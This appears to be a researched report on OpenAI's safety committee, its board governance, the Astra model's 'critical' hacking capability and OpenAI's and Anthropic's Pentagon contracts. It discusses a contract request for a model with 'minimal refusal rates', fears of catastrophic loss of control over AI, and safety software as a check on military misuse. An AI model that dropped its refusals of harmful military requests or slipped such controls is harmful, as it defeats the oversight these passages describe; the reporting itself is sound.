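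The committee soon had to consider a related risk. OpenAI had found that its next model, Astra, reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in the framework it uses to decide when models are safe. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had never updated the framework to specify safeguards for a model at that level, and was improvising them. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training and testing and announced new safeguards on 18 August. It restarted its largest training run ten days later and released Astra in early September.

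Syzov (2026) wrote in a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report that the committee has the final say on such releases. It therefore presumably let this one go ahead. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by then. Meanwhile, the California attorney general's office had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page that grades the company on its promises to the states. In October, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents.

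### Part-time members and borrowed staff

In its September 2026 report, Not For Private Gain argued that the committee might be too weak for this work. All its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation had hired people to make grants but still had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified that the Group was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported that Musk's lawyer similarly complained in his closing argument that the Foundation had hired its first employees only a month before the trial.

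The committee has no staff of its own, but it can draw on OpenAI's experts, which partly makes up for this. Kolter told the court that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field, 2026). They know the models far better than any small staff at the Foundation could. But they report to the managers whose decisions the committee is supposed to check, and without its own staff the committee will find it hard to tell when a briefing has left something out.

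The directors could do something about this themselves. Under the California agreement, the Group must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. If the SSC lacks staff, its members and their fellow directors have either not asked for more or not insisted. Nakasone, who ran two very large organizations, would know what a committee like this needs to check what it is told.

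Outside evaluators could also help, especially since the directors are part-time and the evaluators do not work for OpenAI's managers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how, in November 2026, the company began letting four AI research groups (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

The overlap between the boards grew in July 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation announced that two finance executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, had joined both. The coalition objected that Nubank and BNY were significant customers of OpenAI. LAist reported that OpenAI had earlier not answered questions from the news organization CalMatters about how it would protect the Foundation's independence.

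On 9 September 2026 OpenAI met some of these objections by appointing Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board and the SSC. He joined the Group's board only as a non-voting observer. Christiano had led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) from 2017 to 2021, helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He was also advising the US government's centre for AI standards, and the OpenAI Foundation said that in that job he would recuse himself from anything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

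Christiano brought knowledge that Nakasone lacks about how models come to pursue aims their makers did not intend. He was also unusually blunt for a new director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He said his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge the company by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The committee does poorly by that standard, since the public learned of its two formal delays through a lawsuit and still does not know the reasons for them.

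*OpenAI Report Card* accepted that Christiano's arrival met the states' demand for a second director who served only the Foundation, but called it the bare minimum. Delaware required only that two such directors be in place within a year. California's agreement requires that "at least one current" director besides the chair serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" meant current in October 2025, someone already on both boards, such as Nakasone, D'Angelo or Seligman, should have given up their seat on the Group's board. OpenAI's own structure page had said a Foundation director would "transition" to serving there exclusively. The company recruited Christiano instead, so neither Nakasone nor the others had to give up a Group seat. Assuming all four members from 2024 remain, three of the safety committee's five members still sit on both boards.

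### Nakasone's own part

These accounts mostly describe the committee as a whole. OpenAI's 2024 notice does not attribute any of the security measures to a particular member, and in the testimony quoted in Not For Private Gain, Kolter spoke of what "we" had done. Neither source shows how Nakasone voted on the two delays or whether he wanted more of them. He shares responsibility for the committee's decisions, but they are poor evidence of his own views, because one colleague could have driven the requests for delay and another resisted them.

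Inside Philanthropy judged that his expertise suits the Foundation's interest in making society resilient to AI, particularly in "biosecurity and model safety". This overstates the fit, because his knowledge is more relevant to whether a foreign intelligence service could steal a model, or whether a model like Astra would make hackers much more dangerous.

Besides serving on the committee, Nakasone has his institute at Vanderbilt, where he says he wants "policymakers who can code, and coders who understand policy", and a post with WitnessAI, a company that sells security for businesses using AI. This work keeps him in touch with current threats, but it takes time. His colleagues are busy too, so the coalition's complaint about part-time members has some merit.

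Nakasone almost certainly remains on the boards of both the Foundation and the Group. OpenAI's structure page, in a version from before the July 2026 appointments, lists him among eight Foundation directors. Vélez, Vince and Christiano bring the total to eleven. *OpenAI Report Card* also counted eleven in the autumn and found that all but Kolter and Christiano were also directors of the Group. The structure page does not list the SSC's members, but Inside Philanthropy's profile of the board places Nakasone on the committee, and the Foundation's announcement of Christiano's appointment mentions no departures.

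## 2025 and 2026: OpenAI's defence work and Nakasone's public statements

In December 2024, six months after Nakasone joined its board, OpenAI formed a partnership with the American defence company Anduril. The companies planned to combine OpenAI's models with Anduril's data on drone threats, according to *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026). OpenAI's usage policy had banned military work, which includes countering drones, until January 2024.

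In June 2025 OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million over two years, to develop prototypes. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that Google, xAI and Anthropic also agreed that year to build military versions of their models, for uses that included logistics, intelligence decisions and "warfighting".

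Biddle obtained a later, expanded version of OpenAI's contract through a freedom of information lawsuit. It included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would turn down as few military requests as possible. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted the expanded version. OpenAI denies agreeing to the wording on refusal rates. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the released text appeared to be an early draft, and that the Pentagon had removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it.

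The Pentagon's handling of the matter did not help OpenAI's case. A government lawyer first confirmed that the text was the signed contract, then told The Intercept a few hours later to disregard the confirmation. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. Still, the agency may have released the wrong file by mistake, so it remains unclear whether the text was the signed contract. This matters because OpenAI has presented its control over what its models will refuse as a main protection against military misuse.

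### The agreement for classified systems

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new language. The company refused on 26 February. These dates come from the later court opinion, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

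President Trump then ordered the government to phase out Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a designation that bars a supplier from military work. On 27 February, Altman announced that OpenAI had reached its own agreement to put its models on classified systems.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department, lists three "red lines". The Pentagon may not use the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to automate high-stakes decisions such as scoring citizens.

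The contract language OpenAI published is weaker than this list. It lets the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes", which is very close to what Anthropic had refused. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control, so the restriction might weaken if the Pentagon relaxed its policy. OpenAI answered that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. But in the published clauses, only the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has a version date, January 2023. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act appears with the year Congress passed it, 1978, although Congress has changed it since. The rest of the contract might settle the point, but OpenAI has not released it.

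OpenAI's technical argument is better. The company runs the models in the cloud, with its own safety software, and does not install them on "edge devices" such as a computer aboard a drone. An autonomous weapon that must work while its communications are jammed would need a model on board, so this arrangement excludes an important class of weapons. That alone would not stop a model in a data centre from choosing targets for a connected weapon. To prevent that, OpenAI relies on its software, employees with security clearances who work alongside the military, and its right to end the contract if the government breaks it.

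It is uncertain how far the company could enforce its limits. Altman told employees that Hegseth would have final authority over how the Pentagon used the contract, according to a CNBC report cited in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026). Michigan Public reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the agreement.

### Do the revised terms exclude the NSA?

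The first version prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which seemed to permit monitoring with some constraints. After heavy criticism, OpenAI announced new language on 2 March that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon also accepts that this forbids "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including by using personal data bought from companies.

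The mention of purchased data was a real improvement. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, had told a questioner on X that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to acquire or analyse commercially available data at scale. Senator Wyden told The Intercept that the Pentagon had done so for years. Nakasone, an OpenAI director, could have corrected her, because he had confirmed to Wyden while running the NSA that the agency bought internet records.

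Critics focused on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". Agencies call it "incidental" collection when they pick up Americans' messages while targeting foreigners. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that the wording would let the department do largely what it wanted and then say it hadn't meant to.

Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would consider compiling dossiers on private citizens from government and commercial databases to be "surveillance". If he is right, the new language on purchased data would not prevent one of the uses people fear most. Carson is not neutral, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but OpenAI has not published a definition of the term that addresses his concern.

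OpenAI wrote that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services. Neither of the two new clauses that OpenAI quoted contains this assurance, and Carson did not believe it was in the contract at all. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, said that a real exclusion would be written into the contract and that only publishing the contract could clear up the doubt.

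OpenAI also left open the possibility of serving those agencies later. The company says on its website that this would require "a new agreement", while Altman described a "follow-on modification" to the existing one, which sounds like a smaller step. Mulligan wrote that she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place", but did not say what those safeguards were.

The exclusion, if it is binding, partly addresses Snowden's warning about AI and stored surveillance data, since the NSA holds a great deal of that data. But it covers only the Pentagon's intelligence agencies. Cyber Command, which Nakasone also led, is a military command, so the published wording does not clearly bar it from using the models. The exclusion also does not affect the NSA's legal power to demand users' conversations from OpenAI.

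The NSA has since sought access to AI models by another route. In August 2026 its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" of them and would have a key role in the government's new voluntary testing programme, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The official did not name the companies taking part. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is different from using it to analyse intercepted messages, and OpenAI's March statement did not cover testing.

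### Anthropic's designation in court

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the company's products removed within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two separate legal powers against it, and the results conflict.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic, calling the government's action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin found that officials had wanted to make an example of the company for criticizing the government. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can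 label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The Washington majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to keep it from performing tasks the department considered authorized. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly enforces limits on its own product is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

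The majority's reasoning could become a problem for OpenAI too. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety software, so it could also block a use that the Pentagon considers lawful. It has no contract dispute like the one that counted against Anthropic, but it would have to consider the ruling before starting one.

Anthropic petitioned against the decision on 13 October. On 20 November, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

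### More military customers, and a former Army secretary

OpenAI's own agreement appears to remain in force. In September 2026 Evans still referred to "our executed contract", and the company has taken on more military work since the spring. *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported that ChatGPT was due to appear on the Pentagon's internal AI service that month. In November OpenAI gave NATO access to its most advanced cybersecurity AI, and NATO staff built and deployed AI agents with the company's help in an exercise that month (Tucker, 2026, *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*).

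On 2 November OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll as senior counselor for national security modernization. He had resigned as Army secretary two months earlier after reported clashes with Hegseth. OpenAI said Driscoll would advise its leaders and outside partners, with a focus on US allies, and help its staff understand what national security institutions need. At the Pentagon he had pushed the department to buy commercial software instead of custom-built systems, a change that suits a company like OpenAI.

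Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, told Fortune that hiring Driscoll continued a "trend" of recruiting significant government officials to strengthen OpenAI's business with agencies. Rogelberg's article cites Nakasone's appointment as an earlier case. But OpenAI hired Driscoll expressly to work on national security with governments, whereas it gave Nakasone a vote on its board and a part in overseeing safety. Driscoll's appointment is good evidence of what OpenAI wanted in late 2026, but less so for June 2024, when Nakasone was appointed.

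### What Nakasone has said

Nakasone gave his fullest account of why he joined OpenAI in a spring 2025 interview with The Record, *Gen. Paul Nakasone says China is now our biggest cyber threat*. He said it was "the only board I really wanted to get on" after leaving government, and that he "went after" it because the company mattered so much to the future of the nation and of democracies. That reason was much broader than the cybersecurity needs OpenAI cited when it appointed him.

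Most of the interview was about China, which Nakasone said had overtaken every other adversary in cyberspace. Chinese hackers had planted malicious code in American infrastructure, including a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. He concluded that they wanted to be able to cause havoc in a future crisis, since a water system held no intelligence to gather.

He also described how hackers who broke into American telephone companies had used large language models to pick out particular people from the data they collected. Snowden had warned about a very similar combination of AI and surveillance data, but Nakasone was describing its use by a foreign government. He expected AI to have an "incredible impact" on American intelligence as well, starting with translation.

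Nakasone said that Pentagon policy always kept a human "in the loop" for lethal targeting, while America's adversaries had no such scruples. Asked whether AI might make such decisions itself, he said a lethal strike was "perhaps not" acceptable, but wondered whether software that searched a network for weaknesses and repaired them always needed a person's approval. He thought adversaries would force the United States to decide. OpenAI's later contract ties its weapons limit to the same Pentagon policy, so that limit would be tested if pressure from adversaries led the Pentagon to change its rules.

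Nakasone told The Record that he had no current relationship with the government and was in a cooling-off period. But he remained active in national security circles. At his institute's 2025 summit on modern conflict, he interviewed Altman, who joined by video, about AI's national security challenges and opportunities (Vanderbilt University, 2025). The event gave Altman a friendly audience shortly before OpenAI won its Pentagon contract, although nothing suggests a connection.

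In August 2025 Nakasone spoke at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, with its founder, Jeff Moss. According to Wired, he predicted that technology companies would find it very hard to stay neutral. OpenAI had by then held its Pentagon contract for two months. Some of the audience were hostile. According to Poulson's *When counterculture and empire merge*, the activist Jeremy Hammond, who had served a prison sentence for hacking an intelligence contractor, called Nakasone a "war criminal" as the talk ended, and the conference ejected Hammond.

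On 2 March 2026, the day OpenAI revised its agreement, Nakasone said at an Aspen Institute conference in California that labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk was "just not right". Axios' *Not a supply chain risk* reports that he warned that singling out one American company could undo the Pentagon's decades of work to win Silicon Valley's trust. "We need Anthropic. We need OpenAI," he said, and he wanted all such companies to be "partnering with our government".

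Nakasone said that surveillance had to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and important presidential orders. OpenAI's contract cites much the same authorities. This standard will not satisfy people who think the law allows too much. But he also called on lawmakers to think harder about how to monitor military uses of AI, which would let people outside both the Pentagon and OpenAI do some of the checking.

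He returned to partnership between government and business in a podcast for the Army War College, which War Room (2026) published on 31 August.

### Did Nakasone influence the defence work?

Nakasone publicly criticized the president and the defense secretary on behalf of a competitor, which is real evidence that he is independent of the administration. His criticism does not show that he is independent of OpenAI, because the company had itself opposed the designation two days earlier. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, since a government that could blacklist one AI company over contract terms could do the same to another.

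His reasons for objecting also fit the critics' account of where OpenAI was heading. He opposed the designation largely because it would discourage AI companies from working with the government. Two years after retiring from the NSA, he also spoke of the public's need to trust "us", and explained that he meant "the National Security Agency, our intelligence community". He seems to disagree strongly with the defense secretary while still wanting the country's AI companies to work closely with its military and intelligence agencies.

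There is no public evidence that Nakasone helped to win or shape a contract. Altman and Mulligan did most of the public explaining of the February agreement, and OpenAI's account of it does not mention him. Three rivals signed Pentagon agreements in 2025 without him on their boards. Anthropic reached classified systems before OpenAI, which says it held back at first because its safeguards were not ready. OpenAI's opening came in February 2026, when Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms.

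The contracts followed Nakasone's appointment, but that does not show that he caused them. He could have privately advised colleagues on what the Pentagon wanted, and a cooling-off period would not necessarily have prevented that. As a director, he may also have discussed or voted on the agreement, but OpenAI has not published any record of the board's deliberations.

Not For Private Gain asked whether the Safety and Security Committee had reviewed the Pentagon agreement. There is no public answer, and OpenAI's long description of the safeguards does not mention the committee. Either the committee reviewed the agreement, and Nakasone helped judge the safety of a contract with the department where he had spent his career, or OpenAI put its models on classified military systems without consulting the board committee responsible for their safety.
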